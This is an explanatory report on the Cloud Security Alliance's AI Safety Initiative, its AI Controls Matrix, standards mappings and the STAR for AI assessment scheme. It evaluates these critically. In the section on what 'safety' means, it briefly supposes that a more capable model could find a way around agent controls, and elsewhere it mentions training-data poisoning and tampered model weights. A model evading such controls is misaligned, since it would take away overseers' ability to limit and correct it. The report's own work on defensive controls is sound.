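# The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Safety Initiative and AI Controls Matrix

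## The Cloud Security Alliance and its AI Safety Initiative

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is a nonprofit association of the computer security industry, based in Seattle. It publishes security guidance, sells training and exams, and runs a public registry where companies post assessments of their security. In December 2023 it launched the AI Safety Initiative with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Initiative's best-known product is the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a list of safeguards for organisations that build or use AI. CSA has since built an assessment scheme, STAR for AI, on that list and has started work on an extension to catastrophic risks. Most public information about the programme comes from CSA's own announcements, so the few outside records, mainly tax filings and standards bodies' papers, are especially valuable as evidence.

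### Founding, members and money

Some sources date the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) to 2008, when its founders planned it, and others to 2009, when it was announced and incorporated. According to CSA's *History*, Jim Reavis gave a talk at a forum for security chiefs in Las Vegas in November 2008, and he and Nils Puhlmann then outlined a mission for the new group. Meetings with industry leaders that December settled the founding. The Cloud Security Alliance (2009) announced its formation on 31 March, set its formal launch for 21 April at the RSA Conference, a large security trade show, and incorporated that year. In early trade press coverage, Taft's *New Cloud Security Alliance Forms* (2009) named the same two founders.

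CSA is a business league for tax purposes, as chambers of commerce are, and ProPublica's *Cloud Security Alliance* notes that donors cannot deduct gifts to it. In 2024 it took in $8.81 million, of which $8.74 million came from its own programmes and nothing from donations, according to the tax data in Civic Intelligence's *Cloud Security Alliance*. It spent $9.50 million and had 57 employees. Its debts exceeded its assets by $1.65 million, which is less serious than it looks because two thirds of those debts were obligations to deliver services that customers had already paid for. Its revenue has grown almost sixfold from $1.5 million in 2011, but it is still small next to the companies whose AI it writes guidance for.

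Companies join the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) as corporate members, and its newer enterprise tiers include analyst support, workshops and regular reviews of members' progress. Individuals take part through working groups and local chapters, of which CSA counted 110 in 2023. Many member companies also sell the kinds of service that CSA's guidance covers, which is normal for an industry body but raises the question of who checks whom.

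### Controls, questionnaires, audits and certificates

CSA's approach to AI reuses tools that it built for cloud computing. Their basic unit is the control, a stated safeguard that an organisation should have in place and that an assessor can check. For example, "Remove a departing employee's access within one working day" is a control because an assessor can compare the list of leavers with the access logs. In 2010 CSA collected controls for cloud services in the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM), and it matched them to other standards and regulations so that a provider could reuse the same evidence.

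A companion questionnaire, the CAIQ, turns the controls into questions that a cloud provider answers to assess itself. The provider can publish the result in the STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk) Registry, which dates to 2012 according to CSA's own history. Companies reach STAR Level 1 this way, according to one member's description on the Cloud Security Alliance members' page. Because the answers are public, customers can quote them back to the provider.

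In an audit, someone from outside the company examines the evidence by reading policies, interviewing staff and testing a sample of cases. In certification, a certification body then issues a certificate stating that the organisation meets a named standard, for a defined scope and a limited time. In 2013, CSA added STAR Certification, which builds on ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security. STAR Attestation followed in 2014 and relies on an auditor's report instead of a certificate.

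None of this proves that a service is secure. An auditor who samples forty employee departures and finds that the company closed every account on time has learned that one process works, but not whether a hacker can get in another way. The gap between passing an audit and being safe can be wider with AI, since a company can run excellent access controls around a model that gives dangerous advice.

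The registry passed 100 entries in 2015, and by mid-2026 CSA put the number of assessments at more than 3,400, including both self-assessments and certifications. In a 2021 CSA statement, its technology chief Daniele Catteddu said the registry had "fast become a mandate for enterprise users" who vet their suppliers. He had an interest in saying so, but it is plausible that suppliers make entries because large customers ask for them, without any law requiring it.

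### How the Initiative began

CSA's work on generative AI began with a white paper, *Security Implications of ChatGPT*, which it released at the RSA Conference in 2023. The paper was popular, and on 20 July the Cloud Security Alliance (2023) appointed Caleb Sima, who had co-founded two security companies, to chair a new AI Safety Initiative and develop a strategy and a portfolio of guidance. CSA reasoned that chatbots were spreading as cloud computing had, as services that anyone could try without buying equipment, so its cloud tools needed to be adapted rather than replaced.

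The full launch followed on 12 December 2023. The Cloud Security Alliance (2023) named the five companies as partners and said that experts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency for civilian cyber defence, were also taking part. It reported more than 1,500 expert participants, the most for any initiative in its history. This figure counts people who signed up, so it doesn't show how many wrote anything. CSA wanted the work to complement government programmes "with a healthy degree of industry self-regulation", a phrase quoted in SecurityWeek's *New AI Safety Initiative Aims to Set Responsible Standards for Artificial Intelligence*.

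Four working groups had begun to meet by then: AI Technology and Risk, AI Governance & Compliance, AI Controls, and AI Organizational Responsibilities. CSA has explained their division of labour rather poorly. On its page for the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Initiative*, it mentions four groups but describes only two, one of them under a different name. Their subjects and output are a better guide:

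- The Technology and Risk group studies what can go wrong with models. One of its members, Vani Mittal, was a lead author of CSA's paper on model risk.
- The Controls group works on safeguards, in line with the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The AICM belongs to its field.
- The Organizational Responsibilities group deals with who inside a company does which job.
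- The Governance & Compliance group, going by its name, handles laws and internal rules.

Volunteers have done much of CSA's writing since 2009, when dozens of them researched, wrote and edited its first white paper. A working group prepares a draft, and CSA posts it for public comment until a set date before publishing the final version. CSA's *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping*, for example, was open for comment until 10 July 2025. CSA invited the public to check the comparison for accuracy, completeness and practical use, but the invitation gave them no vote.

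CSA also runs a "labs" site, where it posts research notes written with the help of AI. The notes are labeled as having had no official CSA review, but they carry CSA's name and can look much like its reports. A reader who wants to cite CSA's position should check whether a document is one of these notes.

### Councils, ambassadors and the five companies

An Executive Leadership Council sits above the working groups, and CSA says it sets a "north star" for good practice. All five partner companies have people on the council. Its members include Anthropic's security chief Jason Clinton, Yonatan Zunger of Microsoft, Anish Karmarkar of Amazon's cloud business and Christine Lai of CISA. CSA has not kept the member list up to date. In mid-2026 the list still placed Phil Venables at Google Cloud, months after CSA had called him a former employee.

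Another council is open to every corporate member. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Initiative Corporate Member Leadership Council*, the council oversees CSA's AI work and helps shape strategy. Members therefore have a say in the programme as well as access to its results. A separate council of nonprofits is meant to bring in a broader view.

Companies can also become Premier AI Safety Ambassadors. In March 2025, CSA named Airia, Deloitte, Endor Labs, Microsoft and Reco as the first five (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Ambassadors promote responsible AI in their own organisations and across the industry, and receive a badge. The announcement specifies neither a fee nor a test that companies must pass, but it praises the five for leadership in "providing relevant security solutions". The programme seems much more like sponsorship than assessment, so customers should not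 take the badge as evidence about an ambassador's AI.

The five founding partners' documented contributions are modest. Each has had a seat on the leadership council, and Microsoft became an ambassador. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied quotations for the launch, but Amazon and Microsoft did not. In its main announcements about the Initiative and its successor, CSA does not credit any of the five with specific funding, staff hours or text. Their employees may well have done a good deal of drafting as volunteers, but the phrase "in partnership with" five leading AI companies suggests a commitment that the public record does not establish.

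### Guidance papers and a credential

By March 2026 the Initiative had produced more than 30 white papers, by CSA's count. One of the more concrete is the *AI Model Risk Management Framework* of July 2024. Model risk is the harm that can follow when an organisation relies on a model that is biased, wrong or open to misuse. In its summary of the paper, the Cloud Security Alliance builds the framework from four components:

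- **Model cards** describe a model: its purpose, how well it performs, and where it should not be used.
- **Data sheets** do the same for the data behind it, such as where the data came from and whom it leaves out.
- **Risk cards** record the particular ways in which the model could cause harm, and what the organisation is doing about each one.
- **Scenario planning** means working through hypothetical situations before they happen.

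The components inform one another. For example, if a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, the data sheet might show that the training records include few self-employed people. The model card would then include a warning against relying on the model for such applicants, and a risk card would list unfair refusals as a hazard. In a planning exercise, staff could ask what happens if a recession pushes thousands of people into self-employment. The method depends on the honesty and skill of the people who fill in the cards. It organises what a company knows about its model but does not by itself uncover a fault that nobody has looked for.

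A companion paper, *AI Organizational Responsibilities – Core Security Responsibilities*, covers roles and ownership, which matter because safeguards tend to lapse when no one owns them. It uses a RACI chart, which shows who does each task, who answers for it, who is consulted and who is informed.

CSA offers individuals the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) certificate, which it developed with Northeastern University. *Back the Future of Trusted AI Leadership*, CSA's fundraising page for the credential, describes holders as trained in governance, risk management and AI security. CSA has planned versions for executives, for security staff who work with AI agents, and for high-school students. The certificate is evidence of what a person has learned, not of whether their employer runs a safe system.

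### The CSAI Foundation

On 23 March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) launched the CSAI Foundation, a charity for AI security and safety, and called it the next stage of the Initiative. It cited the spread of AI agents, systems that take actions by themselves, such as sending messages, changing files or spending money. In CSA's view, the risk had moved from single models to networks of agents. The Foundation's slogan for 2026 is "Securing the Agentic Control Plane", which means controlling how agents identify themselves, what they may do and how anyone can tell whether to trust them. CSA also said it wanted to operate some of the infrastructure as well as publish good practice.

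CSA may also have had a financial motive, though it does not mention one. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity but not to a business league, and CSA had reported no donations in 2024. The legal entity also existed before the launch. The charity directory entry for the *Cloud Security Alliance AI Foundation*, which appears to be the same body, dates its tax exemption to July 2024. According to filing data at Civic Intelligence, it had no revenue that year and spent $2,398 on legal fees.

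CSA calls the Foundation independent, but "separately incorporated" would be more accurate based on the 2024 filing. In that filing, all three of the Foundation's listed directors, including Reavis, also sat on CSA's ten-member board, and the two bodies shared staff. The board may have changed since then.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation* page lists four "Vanguard" members as "underwriting the mission": the security companies Rubrik, Qualys and Zscaler, and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. CSA announced them in *Qualys, Rubrik, and Zscaler Join CSAI Foundation as Vanguard Members* (2026) without giving funding amounts. Qualys and Zscaler had also backed CSA when it was founded in 2009. None of the five AI companies from the 2023 launch is a Vanguard member.

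The Foundation soon took over two specifications for AI agents, as CSA announced in *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026). CSA calls these "acquisitions", but the owner of one specification donated it, and the founder of the other agreed to hand over stewardship.

Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) came from Vanta, a corporate member of CSA. It is an open specification for securing an agent's actions as the agent takes them, taking into account context, policy, intent and behaviour. For example, if an agent that handles invoices tries to pay a supplier it has never dealt with, such a system could stop the payment and call a human, even though the agent has valid access to the bank account.

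Josh Woodruff, founder of MassiveScale.AI, created the Agentic Trust Framework (ATF), which applies "zero trust" to agents. Zero trust is the security principle that a system should verify every request, even those from inside the network. Woodruff still leads work on ATF, and AARM's founder, Herman Errico, still leads work on AARM.

Some of the Foundation's plans go well beyond what it can currently do. In March it announced that it would run an authority for assigning official identifiers to security flaws in AI agents, under the international CVE system. CSA had been authorised by late April, but THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026) reported that the initial scope covered only flaws in CSA's own software tools.

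### Ties to standards bodies

CSA's guidance is voluntary for companies. Its most formal link to international standards is with ISO and IEC, which jointly publish standards for information technology. CSA obtained a Category C liaison with their information security committee, SC 27, which let it take part in working groups (Cloud Security Alliance, 2011). It later rose to Category A, and by the time it hosted the committee's meetings in New Zealand, it was also convenor of one working group (Cloud Security Alliance, 2017). ISO still lists it in Category A.

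Under the ISO/IEC directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), CSA's status as a Category A liaison lets it appoint experts to working groups, where they help draft standards in a personal capacity. CSA can argue for a clause, but only national bodies vote on the result. Liaison status does not make CSA's own documents ISO standards.

The more relevant committee for AI is SC 42, which produced ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI in an organisation. CSA was further behind there. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Minutes from the ISC Meeting Held Thursday February 20, 2025* (2025), the five attendees were still discussing how to apply for a liaison with SC 42, although CSA was already designing an AI audit scheme close to ISO/IEC 42001. The Cloud Security Alliance's *International Standardization Council Working Group* page says the council coordinates all of CSA's standards work. New members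 can join the council only by a majority vote of existing ones.

CSA describes its connection to NIST as alignment, meaning it designs its documents to fit NIST's frameworks. Anyone can do that, and it doesn't imply that NIST endorses the documents.

CSA has a more direct link to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open-source project under the standards body OASIS. CSA gained a seat on CoSAI's Technical Steering Committee in March 2026. The Coalition for Secure AI (2024) named Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among its founding sponsors. All five of CSA's partners had therefore joined a second coalition on much the same subject within eight months of the first, which suggests that they never regarded CSA as the only organization for this work. CSA's seat on the committee should help prevent duplicate work.

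### What "safety" means at CSA

In AI research, "safety" often refers to whether an AI does what people intend, and whether they can correct or stop it when it does not. Security means protecting a system from attackers, and governance concerns who makes decisions and who is accountable for the outcome. CSA uses "safety" for all three. When Sima became chair, he said, "In the cybersecurity industry, our priority is safety." Most of CSA's output, however, concerns security and governance, and even its safety credential trains people in governance, risk management and security.

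The fields do overlap. A thief who steals a powerful model can strip out its safeguards, and an agent with too much access can do damage whatever causes it to misbehave. The turn to agents brings the fields closer, because a block on unapproved payments works the same way whether a hacker has hijacked the agent or the model has gone wrong by itself. But such a block only limits the damage, and does not show whether the model is trustworthy or whether a more capable one would find a way around it. At the launch, CSA promised to prepare for "much more powerful AI systems", and its most direct attempt to do so is the planned Catastrophic Risk Annex, which covers loss of human oversight.

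## The AI Controls Matrix and how it compares with other standards

The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is a free spreadsheet with one row for each control. Each row gives the control's identifier (such as MDS-08), its title, a short statement of the requirement, and several columns showing who and what the control concerns. CSA also publishes a questionnaire, guides for companies and auditors, and comparisons with other standards to go with it.

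CSA has described the scope of the matrix in two ways, and the narrower description fits the contents better. In *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, Catteddu (2025) presented it as a framework for "trustworthy AI" and listed explainable decisions and meaningful human oversight among the marks of a trustworthy service. On the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Framework* page, the working group behind the matrix defines its subject as cybersecurity and includes safety, privacy and transparency only as far as they relate to cybersecurity.

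### Domains and attributes

CSA sorts the AICM's controls into 18 domains. In *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, CSA analyst Marina Bregkou (2026) calls the AICM a superset of the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM), CSA's older list of controls for cloud services. The AICM keeps the CCM's 17 domains, one under a new name, and adds Model Security.

The inherited domains are audit; application security; business continuity; change control; encryption; data centres; data security and privacy; governance, risk and compliance; human resources; identity and access; interoperability; infrastructure; logging; incident management; supply chains; threats and vulnerabilities; and endpoint devices such as laptops. Anyone who has been through a cloud security audit would recognise most of them.

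Model Security has only 13 controls, about 5% of the total, but controls in the older domains also address AI. LOG-15 and LOG-16 require companies to log a model's inputs and outputs, and AIS-09 requires them to filter hostile inputs. Even a control that doesn't mention AI can involve AI-specific checks. LOG-13 covers recording who physically enters a site, and an auditor of a model developer would check that the records separately identify access to the specialised AI chips.

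Each control has five attributes, which Catteddu calls pillars:

- Type shows whether the control is specific to AI, specific to cloud computing, or relevant to both.
- Ownership shows which organisations in the supply chain are responsible for it.
- Architectural relevance shows which parts of the system it affects: physical equipment, network, computing, storage, application or data.
- Lifecycle stage runs from preparation through development, evaluation, deployment and delivery to retirement.
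- Threat category links the control to one or more of nine dangers: model manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of sensitive data, model theft, service failures, insecure supply chains, insecure apps or plugins, denial of service, and loss of governance or compliance.

The attributes let a company filter the long list of controls. A team worried about model theft can pick out the controls for that threat, and a team shutting down a chatbot can find those for the retirement stage.

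The type column is also the right place to count AI-specific controls, although neither Catteddu nor Bregkou gives a total from it. Subtracting the number of CCM controls from 247 would not give a reliable count, because a control that is new in the AICM may not be labeled AI-specific. Even the 13 Model Security controls are a mixture, which Bregkou describes as "AI-specific and AI related".

### Who is responsible for what

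The ownership column depends on five roles, which CSA defines on its page for the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025). Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that drafts discharge letters:

- The model provider develops and trains the underlying model.
- The cloud service provider runs the infrastructure that hosts the system.
- The orchestrated service provider supplies the platform that connects models to an organisation's other systems and governs their use. Here it might pass the right patient record to the model.
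- The application provider builds the assistant that the doctors see.
- The AI customer is the hospital, which has to control the risks of using the assistant on its own premises.

One organisation can have several roles. If the hospital built the assistant itself, it would be both application provider and customer.

No company therefore has to implement all 247 controls alone. CSA recommends that a company identify the AI systems to protect, select the controls that fit its role, implement them, and assess the result. Some controls have one owner and others are shared, an arrangement CSA carried over from cloud security. Under STA-05, a provider has to set out who owns each AICM control, and an auditor checks which controls the provider handles itself, inherits from a supplier, or leaves to the customer.

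LOG-08 requires providers to give customers a way to remove sensitive data from logs, but CSA's audit guide treats its use as optional for the customer. If the hospital never uses it, patients' names could remain in the logs even though every provider has met the control.

CSA publishes separate guides for each role, and they describe quite different audits. Auditors following the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* examine infrastructure, identity controls and the separation between customers who share the same cloud. The *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* begins with paperwork checks, such as whether purchasing contracts include audit requirements for vendors.

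### A control on model weights

MDS-08, "Model Integrity Checks", shows how the parts of the matrix work together. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them. Someone who can edit a checkpoint can change how the model behaves, and the edit wouldn't be visible at a glance.

The control requires organisations to calculate a checksum for each checkpoint using a cryptographic hash, a formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string. Organisations must recalculate and compare the checksums at least once a year, or more often if the risk warrants it, and also after the model changes hands.

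Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), a model provider should create a new checkpoint, with its checksum and version, whenever it changes the model. It should record these securely, for example in a log that nobody can alter. It should also compare checksums in both its test and live systems, a duty it shares with orchestrated service providers and application providers.

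The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) lists seven checks for MDS-08. The auditor reads the written procedure, verifies that the hash algorithm is strong, and checks who can access the stored checksums and whether there are backups. The provider also has to show its yearly comparisons, a baseline checksum for every version it has released, a secure way to send checksums to companies that use the model, and a check after each transfer. MDS-08 is one of the easier controls to audit because most of these checks come down to whether the provider has the required record.

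The hospital can do none of this because it never holds the weights. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) gives it one task under MDS-08, which is to demand verifiable evidence of controls on the model's integrity when vetting the application provider. The application provider would presumably need to get some of that evidence from the model provider. CSA's guidance to customers is "Not Applicable" for ten of the 13 Model Security controls.

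Even when a company fully complies with MDS-08, a matching checksum shows only that the model file is the same as when the provider recorded the baseline. The checksum will still match if an attacker poisoned the training data before then, or if someone steals the weights, because copying doesn't change them. A company that compares checksums only once a year could also run an altered model for months before noticing. MDS-09 helps reduce this delay by requiring companies to sign models cryptographically and verify the signature whenever they load one from storage.

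### The other Model Security controls

The remaining controls cover the model from training to failure:

- MDS-01 secures the training pipeline, including its data and code.
- MDS-02 requires scans of model files for vulnerabilities and attacks at each stage and handover.
- MDS-03, MDS-04 and MDS-05 concern documentation. A provider needs a process for writing it, a minimum standard for its contents, and checks that it still matches the current model.
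- MDS-06 calls for an analysis of the attacks that each model might face, and MDS-07 for measures to harden the model against them.
- MDS-10 requires monitoring for sudden changes in performance.
- MDS-11 deals with failures of the model or the systems that serve it.
- MDS-12 covers the risks of open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- MDS-13 calls for secure file formats, since some formats can hide code that runs when a user loads the model.

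The guidance on these controls is uneven. For MDS-04, CSA gives model providers twelve headings for a model's documentation, including sample inputs and a change log. For MDS-07, it advises them in a single line to use "forward and backward alignment techniques", without explaining what those are or how to tell whether they have worked. This is very little guidance, because alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) is a large research field.

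The guides for model providers also contain mistakes. CSA marks MDS-12 as "Not Applicable" in the implementation guide, then lists six checks for the same control in the audit guide. A company that releases an open model could therefore face an audit on a control that CSA told it to ignore. The audit checks for MDS-13 are about the orchestrated service provider's job, apparently because someone pasted them from another guide. These errors are easy to fix, but until CSA fixes them, auditors have to guess what it meant.

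### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

CSA released version 1.0 of the matrix in July 2025, with 243 controls, and added implementation and auditing guidelines that October. Version 1.1 followed in June 2026, with 247 controls, wording revised to match version 4.1 of the CCM, and a questionnaire of 320 questions. Bregkou doesn't name the four extra controls in her announcement. CSA also added a comparison with the AIUC-1 standard and expanded its existing comparison with NIST guidance.

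The Model Security domain was already in version 1.0, although Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* lists it as new in version 1.1. Catteddu had named the domain in July 2025, when the matrix had 18 domains, as it does now. CSA is partly to blame for the confusion, because Bregkou discusses Model Security under the heading "What's New in AICM v1.1" and notes only in brackets that it dates from version 1.0.

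### Mappings to other standards

A mapping is a control-by-control comparison of the AICM with another document. CSA has published mappings to documents of quite different kinds:

- BSI AIC4 is a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Like the AICM, it extends cloud security controls to AI.
- ISO/IEC 42001 covers the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI. Auditors can certify organisations to it, as they can to ISO/IEC 27001 for information security.
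- AIUC-1 is a certification for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. It leaves general IT security to ISO/IEC 27001 and similar schemes.
- The EU AI Act is the European Union's law on AI. It bans some uses and attaches duties to others, such as risk assessment, transparency and human oversight.
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance on identifying and managing the risks of AI, and its companion AI 600-1 deals with generative AI. CSA maps the two together.

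For each AICM control, CSA records whether the other document has no gap, a partial gap or a full gap. Bregkou reports these counts for version 1.1, with CSA's own rating of how well each document aligns with the AICM:

| Document | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | CSA's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 | 210 | 34 | 3 | Highest |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 | High |
| AIUC-1 | 70 | 73 | 104 | High |
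| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | Moderate |
| NIST AI RMF and AI 600-1 | 18 | 119 | 110 | Lower |

The ratings don't follow from the counts. AIUC-1 has more full gaps than the EU AI Act but a better rating. Bregkou says this is because 97 of AIUC-1's 104 full gaps concern matters such as physical security and human resources, which it deliberately leaves to other standards. That is reasonable, but she says NIST also deliberately leaves infrastructure security to a separate catalogue, and NIST still gets the lowest rating. The counts are more useful than the ratings.

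Bregkou describes the other seven AIUC-1 gaps as "genuine AI-specific additions" in the AICM, but two of her examples fit that description poorly. SEF-04 requires companies to rehearse their incident response plans, and STA-09 requires a list of the components in a service's supply chain. Neither requirement mentions AI, though the guidance for both does.

ISO/IEC 42001 has only five full gaps, which is surprising for a standard on managing AI, given how much of the list covers data centres and encryption. Reavis (2025), in *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping*, said that the mapping also points to ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion 27002, whose controls may close partial gaps. Bregkou doesn't say whether CSA counted those standards towards the total. If it did, ISO/IEC 42001 covers less by itself than the table suggests.

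### What the counts mean for the EU AI Act

Every row in the table adds up to 247, the number of controls in the AICM, so the counts seem to show how much of the AICM the other document covers, not how much of that document a company satisfies by using the AICM.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) uses its own matrix as the baseline when it maps other standards. In the *AICM to EU AI Act Mapping* (2025), reviewers took each AICM control and looked for matching provisions in the Act, to find where the law "supports — or fails to address" the control. The *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* is meant to help organisations that already have AIUC-1 certification meet the AICM. CSA took the same approach with its cloud matrix, the CCM. In the *CSA CCM v4.0 Addendum* (2022), for example, it checked a Japanese government scheme for gaps against the CCM.

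In July 2025, Catteddu said that CSA would soon add "reverse mappings", which would show any gaps in the AICM when measured against another standard. Bregkou's list of what comes with version 1.1 doesn't include any reverse mappings.

The EU AI Act fully covers 50 of the AICM's 247 controls, partly covers 112 and doesn't cover the other 85. Many of the 85 are presumably controls on data centres, encryption and devices, which Bregkou says the Act doesn't prescribe. These figures measure how much of the AICM a company would already meet by complying with the Act. They don't mean that adopting the AICM would get a company 20% of the way to complying with the Act.

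The AICM could bring the company much closer to compliance, though how much closer is unknown. Work on logging, documentation and risk assessment would supply evidence for several of the Act's duties. But because CSA made the mapping by going through the AICM row by row, a duty in the Act that matches no control might not appear in it. The company should first list the articles of the Act that apply to its product, then use the mapping to find controls that help with each one. Any requirements these controls don't cover will need separate work.

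The AICM's control on legal compliance, A&A-04, requires an organisation to verify that it complies with the laws that apply to it. CSA's guidance for the control names the EU AI Act, but the organisation still has to consult the Act itself to check that it complies.

### What practitioners think of it

Published reviews of the AICM have been mostly favourable. *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, a review of version 1.0 in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, praised CSA for building on existing frameworks instead of starting again. The reviewer also liked the glossary of AI terms, which could help auditors new to the subject, and the sheet that shows gaps against other frameworks. The review describes the contents of the spreadsheet but doesn't report any attempt to apply the controls.

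Virtualization Review thought the packaging in version 1.1 mattered more than the extra controls, because a company gets the requirements, the questions and the audit steps together. This seems right, since far more organisations have published principles for AI than have written down what an auditor should ask to see.

The audit firm Schellman recommends the AICM as a way to build trust with customers and regulators, and the security vendor Tripwire describes it as a structured and measurable set of controls. They may be right, but they have a commercial interest, because companies that adopt the AICM are potential customers for audits and security products.

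Outright criticism is harder to find, but an outside comparison raises the question of how much of the AICM is new. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* compares the 243 controls of version 1.0 with NIST SP 800-53, a large US catalogue of general security controls that NIST's AI guidance defers to on infrastructure. It estimates that SP 800-53 covers 74.4% of an AICM control on average, and rates coverage as full for 37 controls, substantial for 161, partial for 43 and weak for two. The percentages rest on expert judgement, but they suggest that an organisation with a mature security programme already meets much of the AICM.

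CSA presents the overlap as an advantage. Bregkou argues that companies already using the CCM can extend it to AI "without starting from scratch". But a company can meet many of the controls through its ordinary IT security, so the share it has met is a poor measure of how well it handles risks specific to AI.

Some of the AI controls also have very little detail. The whole requirement of AIS-11 is "Establish security boundaries for agents", with no definition of a boundary or of how strong it has to be. CSA's audit guides add some detail, such as checking the model's built-in refusals and the documented limits on its use. They also advise auditors to use professional judgement because the technology is changing so quickly. That is sensible, but it means two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same agent.

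## STAR for AI: how companies are assessed and who has taken part

STAR for AI is the part of CSA's registry programme that covers AI services. A company can sign a pledge, publish its answers to a questionnaire about the AICM, have an AI grade those answers, or bring in an outside auditor. CSA launched the scheme in October 2025 and has since expanded the auditors' role, so two companies with the same badge may have been checked to different extents.

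At every step the company itself supplies the answers. What varies is who checks them:

| Step | Who checks | Against what | How long it lasts | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Trustworthy Pledge | Nobody | Four general principles | No end date announced | The company's name and logo |
| Level 1 | Nobody outside the company | The AICM | One year | The questionnaire |
| Level 1 with Valid-AI-ted | CSA's AI grader | CSA's guidelines for the AICM | One year | The questionnaire and a badge |
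| Level 2 through ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 or both | A certification body and the AI grader | The ISO standards and the AICM | Three years | The questionnaire and a Level 2 badge |
| Level 2 through SOC 2 | An accounting firm and the AI grader | SOC 2 criteria and the AICM | One year | The questionnaire and a Level 2 badge |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk (STAR)* gives the one-year and three-year periods as rules for the older cloud scheme. CSA has marked at least one AI questionnaire as out of date after a year, so the yearly limit seems to apply to AI questionnaires too. The Level 2 periods probably also apply to AI, but that is less certain.

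### The pledge and Level 1

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) introduced the AI Trustworthy Pledge in June 2025, four months before the rest of the scheme. Signatories promise to put users' safety first, obey the law, be open about their AI systems, make them fair and explainable, and protect personal data. They get a digital badge. CSA did not mention any check on whether signatories keep these promises in its announcement, and the promises are so general that a check would be hard to design. Four of the nine companies CSA named (Airia, Deloitte, Endor Labs and Reco) were already AI Safety Ambassadors.

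The pledge now seems to be optional, because CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* doesn't include it among the steps for getting listed. An earlier CSA page, *CSA STAR for AI*, described it as a precursor to Level 1, and the audit firm Coalfire lists it as a requirement.

For Level 1, a company fills in the AI-CAIQ, the AICM's yes-or-no questionnaire, and submits it to the registry. It also explains how it implements the controls and which parts it leaves to customers. Buyers need to read these explanations as well as the answers, because *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) allows a "yes" for a control with minor gaps, as long as the company documents them and sets a date for closing them. For example, a provider that compares checksums for its main model but not yet for an older one could perhaps answer "yes" to MDS-08.

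### How Valid-AI-ted grades the answers

Valid-AI-ted uses a language model to grade completed questionnaires. CSA introduced it for cloud services in June 2025 and extended it to AI that November. At launch, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) said the service grades each answer and each domain using a standard scoring model based on CSA's implementation guidance. The company gets a private report with feedback on every control and, if it passes, a badge in the registry. CSA members pay nothing and can resubmit as often as they like. Other companies paid $595 at launch and could resubmit up to ten times.

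CSA gave no pass mark in either launch announcement. The scores appear to be percentages, since RegScale, a compliance software company, publicised a score of 97.7% on the cloud version (TechIntelPro, *RegScale Achieves CSA STAR Valid-AI-ted Designation*, 2025). Companies with low scores have little reason to publicise them.

CSA calls the grading "objective, accurate, and rapid", but it announced the service without an error rate or a comparison with human auditors. It wouldn't be hard for CSA to ask several auditors to grade a sample of questionnaires without seeing the AI's grades, then publish how often their grades matched the AI's.

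Perfect grading wouldn't solve the larger problem, which is that the model assesses only what a company has written and doesn't inspect its systems. A polished answer about a control that was never implemented could score higher than a clumsy answer about one that works. Reavis (2025), in *Valid-AI-ted*, described a planned service that would draw continuously on audit logs and system settings. That would be an improvement, but it wasn't part of the launch.

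A company may respond to the feedback by improving its controls or only its answers. CSA also licenses the scoring rubric and prompts to software vendors, who could use them to help clients write answers that pass. In June 2025 CSA said that the badge showed "a robust security baseline". That November, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) more carefully said that the badge meant a self-assessment had met its benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity".

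### How Level 2 changed

When Level 2 opened on 20 November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed AI-CAIQ and a pass from Valid-AI-ted. For the certificate, an outside auditor examined how the company managed AI, but CSA did not require anyone to audit the AICM's controls. Microsoft's own account, *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Vaiti, 2025), is consistent with this. It describes an ISO certificate, published questionnaires and CSA's recognition of their quality. ISO auditors would have looked at some of the AICM's controls anyway, because the AICM overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001. For the other controls, a buyer had only the company's answers and a language model's assessment of them.

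CSA was fairly open about the scheme's limits. It called the scheme an "initial version" and, on an early registry page, *Listings for Zendesk*, described the certification as "provisional". The publicity was less precise. Zendesk's security chief said that Level 2 gave customers "independently validated assurance" of how the company manages AI, which was true of its management system but not of every control in the AICM.

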